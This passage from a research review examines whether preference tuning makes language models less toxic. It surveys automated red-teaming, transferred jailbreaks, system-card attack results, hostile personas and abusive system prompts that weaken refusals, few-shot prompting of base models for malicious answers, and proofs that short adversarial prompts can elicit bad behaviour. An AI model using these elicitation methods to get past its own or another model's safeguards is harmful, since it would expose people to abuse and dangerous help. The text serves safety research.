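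Llama 2's instructions to explain why a question made no sense, instead of answering it incorrectly, probably contributed to these false positives. The attacker wrote muddled questions, Llama 2 tried to explain what was wrong with them, and the classifier mislabeled the explanations as abuse. The classifier was trained on statements about groups of people, so sentences about what children, women or even cats are unable to do may have triggered it.

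An attacker trained against a classifier tends to find the classifier's mistakes, especially when the target rarely produces abusive text. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is toxic and the classifier wrongly flags one clean reply in 200. Before any training, the attacker would find about 50 mistakes for every real success and earn the same reward for both. Training would then make the mistakes more common. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a related case in which two judges often labeled a safe response typical of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models.

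Hong and colleagues checked for this problem, but mostly with other models' replies. When they attacked Dolly-v2-7B, which had only supervised fine-tuning, the Dynabench classifier's scores correlated closely with those of two other classifiers. GPT-4's labels matched Dynabench's for only about 71% of the replies that Dynabench had flagged as toxic. Llama 2's unusual refusals could easily cause more disagreement than Dolly's replies did.

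They also asked 16 people, including themselves and colleagues, to spend five minutes each trying to draw toxic replies from Llama 2. None of the 100 prompts produced a reply that the classifier scored above 0.5. The researchers present this as evidence that automated search finds failures that people miss. But the published examples include incoherent questions about pets, which people looking for abuse don't ask, so the result may be less impressive than it seems. The number of truly toxic replies among the 196 is probably much smaller, and people would have to read them all to count them.

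The study's other targets give some indirect evidence that preference tuning reduces toxic outputs. The same method generated 120,000 prompts against Vicuna-7B, a version of the original LLaMA trained on shared chatbot conversations without preference tuning. About 50,000 different prompts drew replies that scored above 0.9 for toxicity, a far higher success rate than against Llama 2. However, the two targets started from different base models, the researchers judged them with different classifiers, and only Llama 2 had instructions to avoid harmful content. The gap is too large to be chance, but the experiment can't show how much of it came from preference tuning.

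### Reusing attacks on another model

Searching for new attacks on every model takes a lot of computing, so researchers often save successful attacks and try them on other models. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which the attacker develops on the model being tested, from transfer attacks, developed on another model. Two models can't be ranked fairly by comparing one's rate of toxic outputs under direct attacks with the other's under transfer attacks.

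Suppose that models A and B each fail on 10% of all possible prompts, but that their failures are unrelated. A researcher searches for prompts that make A fail and saves 100 of them. Only about ten of these will also make B fail, so B looks ten times safer even though the two models are equally vulnerable. The result would be reversed if the researcher had searched for prompts that make B fail.

This problem is especially difficult when comparing a base model with its tuned version, because prompts selected to find one model's weaknesses may miss the other's. Attacks developed on the base model exploit the way it continues text, and they may fail on the tuned model because it responds to messages differently. Attacks developed on the tuned model often get around refusals, which the base model seldom produces.

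Developers also train models on known attacks. Ganguli and colleagues built their reward model from attacks on the 52B prompted model, then used it to train the RLHF models. Replaying the most successful of those attacks would make RLHF look more effective than it is against new attacks, both because they were chosen for having succeeded against the prompted model and because they had already influenced the RLHF models' training.

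Transferred attacks are still useful because a success proves that the target model is vulnerable, although a failure shows only that one old attack no longer works. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model that worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the same tests, low-skill attackers succeeded 98 to 100% of the time across several kinds of dangerous request.

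Running an equal new search against each model avoids the bias from reused attacks, but one search per model isn't enough because the results depend heavily on chance. When Hong and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning four times against OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, changing only the random seed, it found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 different prompts whose replies scored above 0.9. A single run could have made the model look either almost immune or very vulnerable.

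Even if the attacker searches equally hard against both models, the tuned model can look more robust than it is. The attacker learns from differences between scores, so it learns little if almost every reply is a refusal with a score near zero. Its search may then fail even though successful attacks exist. Starting some searches from attacks that work on similar models would help to distinguish a robust model from a weak attacker.

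### What developers report about current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The results measure compliance with these requests, not abusive language. The table converts the results into the share of answers that facilitated the harm, first for the model alone and then for the consumer app, claude.ai, which adds standing instructions in a system prompt.

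| Model | No system prompt | With the claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% | – |

Fable 5.1 had the highest rate of the five models without a system prompt and almost the lowest with one. The system prompt reduced its rate about elevenfold without changing the model's parameters. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 0.34%. The 5.33% rate is probably on the high side, because Anthropic grades these answers conservatively. Many of the answers it counted against the model refused the explicit request and discouraged the activity, but then gave too much practical detail.

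The multi-turn tests are closer to human red teaming because another Claude model plays the user and responds to what the tested model writes. Policy experts write the persona, goal and tactics for that user. Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1. Without a system prompt, it performed about as well as Mythos 5 overall, but worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Expert reviewers noticed that it was slightly more likely to speak as an extremist when the user framed the request as an academic or historical exercise. This resembles the role-play weakness that Ganguli and colleagues found in their RLHF model four years earlier.

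Anthropic also reports tests of the released product, which combines the model with separate safeguards that can block an exchange. The security company Gray Swan used a trained automated attacker to seek information on 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use queries, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The attacker obtained useful information for two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. This is a strong result for the product, but it can't be credited to preference tuning alone.

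Separate safeguards can hide what the model would do without them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of an OpenAI model with different biological safeguards switched on or off. With the external classifiers disabled, an early version rarely refused requests on one misuse test. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full production safeguards refused every time before and after the update, so testing only the finished product would have missed the difference.

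SecureBio also tested an unreleased version with both the classifiers and the model's own biological safeguards removed. Few tests of a current model come closer to a with-and-without comparison. But this version is still an assistant, not a base model, and the safeguards removed from it covered biology rather than abusive language.

OpenAI's published comparisons are with its previous assistants. Its October 2026 system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, includes tests of multi-turn jailbreaks. According to 鲍's Chinese news report on the card, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, both models resisted these attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget tested. GPT-6 Sol also scored 0.980 for safe responses to severe biological and chemical threats, up from 0.954.

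Gray Swan, an independent tester, compares different companies' models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds on requests for help with weapons. For chemical weapons, it was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If 1.4% is an average over different requests, up to half of those requests could succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts each. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public red-teaming competitions, so at least some are probably transfer attacks for the newest models, and the ranking needs the same caution as any other based on reused attacks.

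Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index in December that combines four public tests with a new one using common adversarial techniques. Models get credit for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones, so an evasive model like the rejection-sampling models of 2022 should not rank first. However, the new test applies common techniques to every model rather than searching for each model's particular weaknesses.

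Government testers have mainly addressed other questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute of the model's alignment and how easily its behaviour can be monitored. These evaluations do not give a rate of toxic outputs or of compliance with harmful requests.

None of these results compares a current model with its own base model. Anthropic and OpenAI compare new models with earlier assistants, which makes sense for deciding whether a release is safer than the last one. But this doesn't measure the effect of tuning, because the earlier assistants had been tuned too. Outside researchers can't easily compare models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon with their base models, because the companies don't release the weights. They could, however, run new searches against the published checkpoints of open models such as Olmo 3.

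## When tuning makes a model more willing to be toxic

People usually prefer an answer that does what they asked, so helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks for abuse. In the invented example of the joke about a neighbour's accent, the worker was comparing the answers for harm and chose the polite one. A worker comparing them for helpfulness might choose the sneer, because it is closer to what the user wanted. Preference tuning would then make sneers more likely after such requests.

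Ouyang and colleagues took the second approach with InstructGPT. They prioritized helpfulness in the training data, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. They asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

### InstructGPT under three instructions

Ouyang and colleagues measured toxicity on 5,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, spread roughly evenly from low to high toxicity. The models completed each opening three times: with no instruction, with an instruction to be respectful, and with an instruction to be biased and offensive. They generated text at temperature 0 and stopped at the first line break, and Perspective scored the continuations. The table gives the average scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, not the share of their outputs that were toxic. Unlike the plain RLHF model, InstructGPT also trained on some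 of GPT-3's original training text during reinforcement learning, to preserve its general abilities.

| Instruction | GPT-3 (base) | SFT | Plain RLHF | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT's toxicity score was 16% lower than GPT-3's when the models were told to be respectful, about the same with no instruction, and 40% higher when they were told to be offensive. The difference between the respectful and offensive conditions was 0.052 for GPT-3 and 0.204 for InstructGPT, so tuning made toxicity about four times as sensitive to the instruction.

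The effect also depended on model size. With 6 billion parameters, InstructGPT scored 0.512 under the offensive instruction, almost double GPT-3's 0.261. With 1.3 billion, InstructGPT scored 0.263 and GPT-3 scored 0.250. The smallest InstructGPT model may have been poor at following the instruction.

The SFT model was no more sensitive to the instruction than GPT-3, which suggests that the increase came from reinforcement learning. The comparison is imperfect because the RLHF models started from a different SFT checkpoint, trained with fewer passes over the examples and some pretraining text mixed in. Some of the SFT model's low toxicity may also reflect poor writing, since human raters found that its continuations fitted the openings worst, and the researchers suspect that many were very short or degenerate.

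On 1,729 of the prompts, human raters and Perspective both rated InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 under the respectful instruction and similar without one. The raters didn't assess the offensive condition, so only Perspective's scores show the increase. But Perspective is best at detecting open abuse, and a near doubling at 6 billion parameters is too large to dismiss as judge error. When told to be offensive, the tuned models also wrote very toxic text after harmless openings, so they were not just continuing the tone of the prompt.

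### Personas and abusive system prompts

Developers who build on a model can usually write their own system prompt. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) used the system prompt to assign 90 personas, most of them historical figures, to gpt-3.5-turbo, ChatGPT's model at the time. The study collected about 500,000 answers, some of them remarks about subjects such as countries, religions and professions, and others continuations of RealToxicityPrompts openings. It also measured how often the model responded, instead of declining, when asked for something toxic.

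| Persona | Chance of responding to a toxic request | Toxicity of remarks | Toxicity of continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| "A good person" | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| "A normal person" | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| "A bad person" | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Dictators (average of 15) | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The scores for remarks are the highest of five answers, mostly to negatively worded requests, so they overstate the toxicity of a typical answer. But the model wrote only one continuation per opening, and the "bad person" persona still raised the continuation score more than fourfold. The "normal person" result is more surprising, because this persona nearly tripled the chance of a response to a toxic request without any instruction to behave badly. This suggests that replacing the default assistant character can weaken refusals by itself. *Persona Features Control Emergent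 Misalignment* (2025) describes a possible mechanism, an internal "toxic persona" feature that responds most strongly to jailbreaks aimed at changing that character.

A direct instruction to be harmful had less effect on the same model. Chern and colleagues found that gpt-3.5-turbo's average toxicity, measured by their own classifier, was 0.18 when told to be harmful and 0.20 when told to be harmless. Text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model with less safety tuning, scored 0.67 when told to be harmful and between 0.21 and 0.41 when told to be harmless. The "uncensored" version of Llama 2 7B Chat behaved like InstructGPT, scoring 0.62 when told to be harmful and 0.35 when told to be harmless, compared with 0.55 for the base model.

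Newer assistants vary widely in how much more toxic a hostile persona makes them. For *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1.4 million answers from four Chinese models. In the worst combinations of persona and request, hostile personas raised median toxicity about ninefold in Qwen-Turbo and more than tenfold in DeepSeek-V3. In Hunyuan, which refused most often, the increase was usually no more than 30%. The researchers excluded refusals from scoring, so Hunyuan's small increase is not simply due to refusals with low toxicity scores.

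Liu and colleagues report that when each request was repeated ten times, the refusal rate fell from about 50% to just above 30% for Hunyuan, and from about 7% to almost zero for DeepSeek. The models kept no memory between attempts, so earlier attempts cannot have made later refusals less likely. The rate probably fell because a prompt counted as refused only if the model refused every time.

System prompts that ask for abuse still make some models released in 2026 more toxic. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compared system prompts that asked for civil replies with ones that asked for abusive replies. A language-model judge scored the replies from 0 to 100, with higher scores for less toxic text. Switching from the civil to the abusive prompts lowered the average score from 89.2 to 19.6 for Llama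 3.3 70B Instruct, and from 91.6 to 20.8 for Qwen3.6 27B. The test used only 42 user messages, all written to invite aggression, but the drops are far larger than the statistical error.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test much like the InstructGPT experiment. Models continued 1,200 toxic openings under system prompts that were neutral, demanded toxicity or prohibited it. The table shows the share of answers that Perspective scored at 0.5 or higher.

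| Model | Neutral | Toxicity demanded | Toxicity prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3.2% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12.6% | 54.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 7.0% | 19.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 21.3% | 67.2% | 10.2% |
| s1.1 14B | 44.8% | 67.3% | 38.4% |

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs, and s1.1 14B learned from worked examples of reasoning. Kini and colleagues compare them with the Llama and Qwen2.5 Instruct models, respectively. When told to be toxic, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct barely changed, while the DeepSeek model became toxic more than half the time. A model's behaviour under a neutral prompt therefore does not reliably predict its behaviour under an abusive prompt.

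Only the InstructGPT and Llama 2 experiments included a base model. The other results show that instructions can make tuned models toxic, but not that these models are more toxic than their base versions would be under the same conditions.

### Willingness and ability

To give a harmful answer, a model has to attempt the task and then succeed at it:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

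The rate of harmful compliance depends on the model's willingness to attempt a request and its ability to give a usable answer. Suppose a base model attempts 600 of 1,000 harmful requests but goes off topic so often that only 60 answers are usable. Its tuned version attempts 100 and gives usable help in 90. The tuned model is less willing, but its rate of harmful compliance is higher, at 9% against 6%. If 300 of the base model's answers and 20 of the tuned model's contain abusive language, a test of toxic wording would rank the base model as worse.

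A sustained harassment campaign or technical instructions take more ability than a crude insult, which a base model can produce by accident. Tuned models told to be abusive can write well. In tests by Herbster and colleagues, the abusive replies scored 85.5 and 91.4 out of 100 for coherence, only slightly below the civil ones.

Base models may be better at answering malicious questions than their replies to plain requests suggest. *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen et al., 2024) tested five base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 240 malicious questions. Given only the question, the models often gave answers that were off topic or lacked detail. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the averages ranged from 2.2 to 3.1. When the researchers put a few example answers before the question, the averages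 rose to between 3.8 and 4.3. Chat models from the same families that the researchers had fine-tuned on harmful data scored lower, averaging 3.0 to 3.9.

These averages are a poor measure of harm, because two of the five qualities are clarity and factual accuracy, and a polite refusal can score well on both. Llama 2 70B averaged 3.29 after examples of a well-behaved assistant, compared with 3.13 with no examples, although its score for obeying the malicious request was only 1.22. The scores for individual qualities are more informative. With harmful examples, scores for obeying the request rose from 3.1–3.9 to 4.2–4.4, and scores for technical detail rose from 1.5–2.2 to 2.9–3.5. The answers therefore became more useful to an attacker, though they were still only moderately detailed.

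A few examples in the prompt can apparently give a base model much of the ability it seems to lack. Tuning therefore helps someone who types a plain request and expects an answer much more than it helps an attacker who knows how to prompt a base model. The experiment did not include unmodified chat models, so it can't show whether a base model with examples gives more harmful help than its tuned version does under attack.

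### Where "tuning makes models safer" fails

Four premises support the general claim that tuning makes models safer, and each can fail separately.

1. People's preferences in training favour the harmless answer even when the user asks for a harmful one. This fails for InstructGPT, whose training data put helpfulness first.
2. What the model learns from those preferences also governs its behaviour under instructions that an attacker chooses. This fails for ChatGPT in 2023, which declined most toxic requests by default but answered nearly all of them as "a bad person".
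3. Later training preserves that behaviour. This fails for s1.1 14B, which was more than twice as likely as its baseline to be toxic under a neutral prompt. It doesn't always fail: DeepSeek's 7B reasoning model based on Qwen was toxic 7.7% of the time, compared with 28.3% for the baseline that Kini and colleagues used.
4. Any gain in ability is too small to cancel the fall in willingness. This fails in the invented example of 1,000 requests. The results from Wang and colleagues make such failures less likely against skilled attackers, who can get competent answers from the base model too.

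The claim that tuning reduces toxicity is much stronger for ordinary use. *DecodingTrust* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, under benign system prompts, were far less toxic than the untuned GPT-3 models. Given 25 tries at each non-toxic opening, they produced at least one toxic continuation for only about 1% of the openings.

### Ranking safety rules above instructions

A defender of preference tuning can reply that InstructGPT behaved this way because of what OpenAI chose to reward. Ouyang and colleagues said the same techniques could train a model to refuse certain instructions, and they planned to try this. Developers have since trained models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which determines which instruction to follow when two conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) says the system prompt usually ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then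 text returned by tools. Under this hierarchy, a jailbreak is a user's attempt to override a higher-ranking instruction to be safe.

Training can strengthen a model's ranking of instructions. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trained models to work out which instruction ranked higher before answering. Their scores on tests with conflicting instructions rose by about 20 percentage points. With safety rules in the system prompt, the attack success rate fell by up to 20 points, even though the conflicts used in training were not specifically about safety.

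Many models still don't apply the hierarchy reliably. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight tuned models on conflicts about formatting, wording and style. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and others favoured neither. Among Google's Gemma 4 models, the system prompt had a stronger effect on the larger ones, so larger models may do better, but the study did not test safety conflicts.

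Kini and colleagues measured toxicity more directly. In their results, a system prompt that prohibited toxic text roughly halved the rate of toxic outputs for Qwen2.5 14B Instruct and cut it sevenfold for Qwen3 4B Instruct. For s1.1 14B, it lowered the rate only from 44.8% to 38.4%.

Even if a model applied this hierarchy perfectly, it would still obey an abusive system prompt, because the hierarchy ranks the system prompt above the user. To protect against the personas and hostile system prompts described above, developers have to train the model to follow safety rules that rank higher still. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's 3.8% rate when told to be toxic may mean that it learned such rules. It may also mean that the abusive prompts had little influence on it, because Llama 3.1 8B was one of the models that usually followed the user over the system prompt in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. Putting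 the same demand for toxicity in the user's message would help distinguish these explanations.

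## Tuning as a reweighting of what the base model would say

InstructGPT produced more abusive text than GPT-3 when prompted to be offensive and less when prompted to be respectful. Both changes make sense if preference tuning adds no new answers and only changes how likely each one is. The mathematics of RLHF supports this account, which predicts that the same tuning will prevent toxic outputs much better on ordinary prompts than under strong attacks.

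### The optimum of the RLHF objective

RLHF maximises average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible solution. For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible answers $y$:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

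The probabilities $\pi(y)$ must add up to 1, and a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ enforces this. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$, and writing the prompt $x$ back in, gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

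The tuned probability of an answer is its starting probability times exp(reward/$\beta$), and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. They also show that maximising the RLHF objective is the same as bringing the model as close as possible to this posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that researchers who treat control as inference already knew the result.

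An exponential is never zero, so every answer that was possible before tuning is still possible at the optimum. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) calls such training "support-preserving". Korbak and colleagues contrast it with a hard rule that gives any text containing a curse word zero probability and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged.

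### The same tuning on an ordinary prompt and an attack

Suppose that for a given prompt every clean answer earns the same reward, every toxic answer earns $D$ less, and $p$ is the chance of a toxic answer. The formula then reduces to a statement about odds:

$$\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}}{1-p_{\text{tuned}}} = e^{-D/\beta}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{start}}}{1-p_{\text{start}}}$$

With $D/\beta = 4$, tuning multiplies the odds of a toxic answer by about 0.018. A prompt that draws toxic answers 20% of the time has odds of 0.25, which fall to 0.0046, a rate of about 0.5%. An attack prompt with a 95% rate has odds of 19, which fall to 0.35, a rate of about 26%. The reward model may also detect toxicity less clearly when it appears inside an attack. If $D/\beta$ is only 1 for the attack prompt, the rate falls only to about 87%.

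| Rate before tuning | After tuning, $D/\beta = 4$ | After tuning, $D/\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 27% |
| 95% | 26% | 87% |
| 99% | 64% | 97% |

In the middle column, the same tuning cuts the rate 44-fold for the 20% prompt but less than fourfold for the 95% prompt. An attacker who regenerated the answer to the 95% prompt ten times would still get at least one toxic answer about 95% of the time. Tuning can therefore bring a large improvement on a fixed list of mild prompts and a small one under attack.

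The "rate before tuning" here is normally the SFT model's rate. The formula covers only the step after SFT, so it does not account for the large drop that Latif and colleagues measured when Olmo 3 went through SFT.

The InstructGPT result fits if the reward model gave obedient responses higher scores, making $D$ negative for prompts that demanded abuse. With $D/\beta = -1$, a 20% toxicity rate would rise to 40%. But if $D$ can take any value for any prompt, the formula can fit every possible result, so it yields a prediction only when researchers first measure $D$ from the reward model's scores.

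A single constant gap is too simple to explain the results of Hawkins and colleagues' test of Llama 2. Tuning roughly halved the number of toxic outputs on severe prompts but didn't reduce it on randomly chosen ones. A constant positive gap should have lowered both.

### Wolf and colleagues' impossibility argument

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that an attacker who chooses the right prompt can raise the chance of abusive output from one in a million to near certainty.

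They assume that every sentence has a true score for a given behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They then describe the model's probability for a whole stretch of text, prompt included, as a mixture of two components:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

The badly behaved component $\mathbb{P}_-$ has a weight $\alpha$ greater than zero. It must also stay bad, with an average score no higher than some negative number $\gamma$ whatever text comes before. Finally, the two components must remain distinguishable. When $\mathbb{P}_-$ writes another sentence, the log-probability of that sentence must be higher under $\mathbb{P}_-$ than under $\mathbb{P}_+$, by more than a fixed amount $\kappa$ on average. (Wolf and colleagues call this amount $\beta$, which here already stands for the drift penalty.)

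The rest of the proof uses Bayes' rule. Each sentence in the prompt is evidence about which component is writing, so after a prompt $s$ the odds in favour of the bad component are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}$$

If the attacker samples the prompt from $\mathbb{P}_-$, each sentence adds more than $\kappa$ to the logarithm of these odds, on average. A long enough prompt therefore overcomes any starting weight. For any small $\varepsilon$, some prompt with the following number of sentences brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$:

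$$n = \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Because the prompt length depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$, making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only $6.9/\kappa$ sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated that for Llama models $\log(1/\alpha)$ could be 18 to 30 and $\kappa$ 5 to 20. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these values give prompts of one to seven sentences, even though the bad component's weight is at most about one in 66 million.

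Under the two theories combined, tuning with $D/\beta = 4$ subtracts 4 from the log-odds of a toxic answer, while a hostile sentence adds at least 5. If the reward gap stayed the same as the prompt grew, one extra hostile sentence would more than cancel the effect of tuning.

Wolf and colleagues tested the argument on Llama 2 13B Chat. They couldn't extract the model's actual bad component, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model on disagreeable statements and sampled prompts from the copy. After about three sentences of prompting, close to the length their fitted values implied, the chat model began to produce disagreeable statements too. A standard prompt telling it to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The attack can therefore work on a real tuned model, but the behaviour tested was disagreeableness in personality statements, which is much milder than most abuse.

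They also extended the proof to other defences. A preset prompt that encourages good behaviour means the attacker needs a longer prompt, and the extra length is proportional to the length of the preset prompt. In a conversation, the model's polite replies count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more in total. Choosing the best of $n$ answers adds only $(\log n)/\kappa$ sentences to the prompt the attacker needs. For the sixteen answers that Ganguli and colleagues drew at each turn, that would be at most about half a sentence. Their crowdworkers still found those models the hardest to attack, which is compatible with the theorem because it guarantees that a short prompt exists, not that an attacker will find it.

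### Is a language model a mixture of good and bad?

Any probability distribution can be split into a better-behaved part and a worse-behaved part, so describing a model as a mixture of the two is a weak assumption. The strong assumption is that the worse-behaved part stays bad and keeps a fixed weight however long the text gets. A model might, for example, have a one-in-a-million chance of writing an abusive sentence regardless of the preceding text. Abuse then has a positive probability, but no prompt can make it more likely, because the model has no persistently abusive component for a prompt to bring out. Wolf and colleagues' summary, which covers "any behavior that has a finite probability", is therefore broader than what they proved.

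Chat models raise another difficulty because a chat template marks which text came from the user, so a hostile user message needn't be evidence that the assistant is hostile too. Developers can train the model to treat hostility as a reason to decline. In the reweighting formula, $D$ could then grow as the attack gets longer and offset the evidence the attacker adds. The Llama 2 experiment suggests that this offset was too weak in at least one tuned model.

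The argument also depends on the model updating on its prompt roughly as Bayes' rule requires. When the order of the examples doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's predictions shouldn't drift, on average, as it reads examples drawn from those same predictions. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* and found violations in three experiments. They also found that the models' uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as it should have, and concluded that learning from a prompt is not Bayesian.

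A model that doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly can still behave roughly as Wolf and colleagues predict. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how the probability of an unwanted behaviour grew as prompts included more examples of it, and fitted a Bayesian curve to the results for Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version. According to the fit, tuning had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back, as the reweighting account predicts.

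Two other results from Arora and colleagues weaken this evidence. Curves with no Bayesian basis fitted the data about equally well, so a good fit doesn't show that the prior is what changed. They also ran DPO on small models trained from scratch on artificial data with known components. DPO changed what the models had learned about each component as well as the components' weights, and it lowered the probability of text from the component it was supposed to favour.

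Wolf and colleagues conjecture that tuning might even make a bad component easier to reach. They estimated that $\kappa$ was about five times larger for the RLHF model than for a pretrained one, so each hostile sentence was stronger evidence. Their estimates used fine-tuned copies as stand-ins for the real components. Suppose tuning reduced $\alpha$ from one in 100 to one in 100 million but raised $\kappa$ from 2 to 10. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the prompt needed would shrink from about four sentences to about two.

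### How long the prompt has to be

The theorem requires only a finite prompt, and with the estimated values a few sentences are enough. This answers the common objection that real models can't accept unlimited prompts. A length limit would matter if each sentence carried much weaker evidence. With $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\log(1/\alpha) = 24$, the attacker would need about 2,800 sentences, roughly the length of a short novel. The required length also grows faster if the two components become harder to tell apart as the text continues.

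Finding the prompt is a more serious obstacle. The proof samples it from $\mathbb{P}_-$, which no attacker can access directly. Fine-tuning a copy of Llama 2 to be hostile worked because the model's parameters are public. Someone attacking a closed model would have to use a copy of another model or search by trial and error. A separate filter could also block long passages of abuse before they reached the model.

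In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a similar conclusion without relying on prompt length. They divide each prompt into a concept, such as a harmful task, and the wording around it, and let the attacker change only the wording. Under their assumptions, some wordings still produce harmful answers after tuning because the model doesn't concentrate its probability on safe answers. They assume that tuned models can still give harmful answers learned in pretraining, citing earlier experiments that drew out such answers just by changing the sampling settings. They also modified the RLHF objective to make safe answers more likely, and report that the modified version beat ordinary RLHF on two sets of harmful requests without making the model less useful.

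Both proofs concern whether a successful attack exists. A model is equally vulnerable in this sense whether one prompt in a trillion works against it or one in ten, but attackers would succeed far more often in the second case.

### How far real training falls short

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways tuning can go wrong. The reward may define the wrong target, or training may fail to reach the target the reward defines.

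Real training misses the target. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest average reward any method could achieve for a given amount of drift from the starting model. Their safety test started from Zephyr-7B, used prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and scored the outputs with a reward model trained on safety preferences. They estimated the limit by drawing 10,000 answers per prompt from the starting model and reweighting them.

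PPO, DPO and GRPO (a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt) all fell well below the limit at every amount of drift tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. Picking the best of $N$ answers from the starting model came close to the limit throughout, but reaching the largest drift required an $N$ of almost 10,000, which takes too much computation for a deployed assistant. Training therefore gains less reward per unit of drift than the formula predicts. The test measured reward rather than toxicity, so it doesn't show how many more toxic outputs result.

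The $\beta$ in a training recipe may also be a poor guide to the strength of the reweighting. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance. A developer who stops early gets a model that has not yet reached its target, so $D/\beta$ would overstate the improvement.

Some evidence supports the formula. Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the drift during RLHF, a relation that Korbak and colleagues said their account did not yet explain. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the formula gives exactly this relation when the reward scores follow a bell curve. Researchers could adapt this method to test the reweighting account directly. They could draw answers from an SFT model, reweight them by reward score, calculate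 the expected toxicity rate and compare it with the tuned model's measured rate.

### Reward errors on unfamiliar prompts

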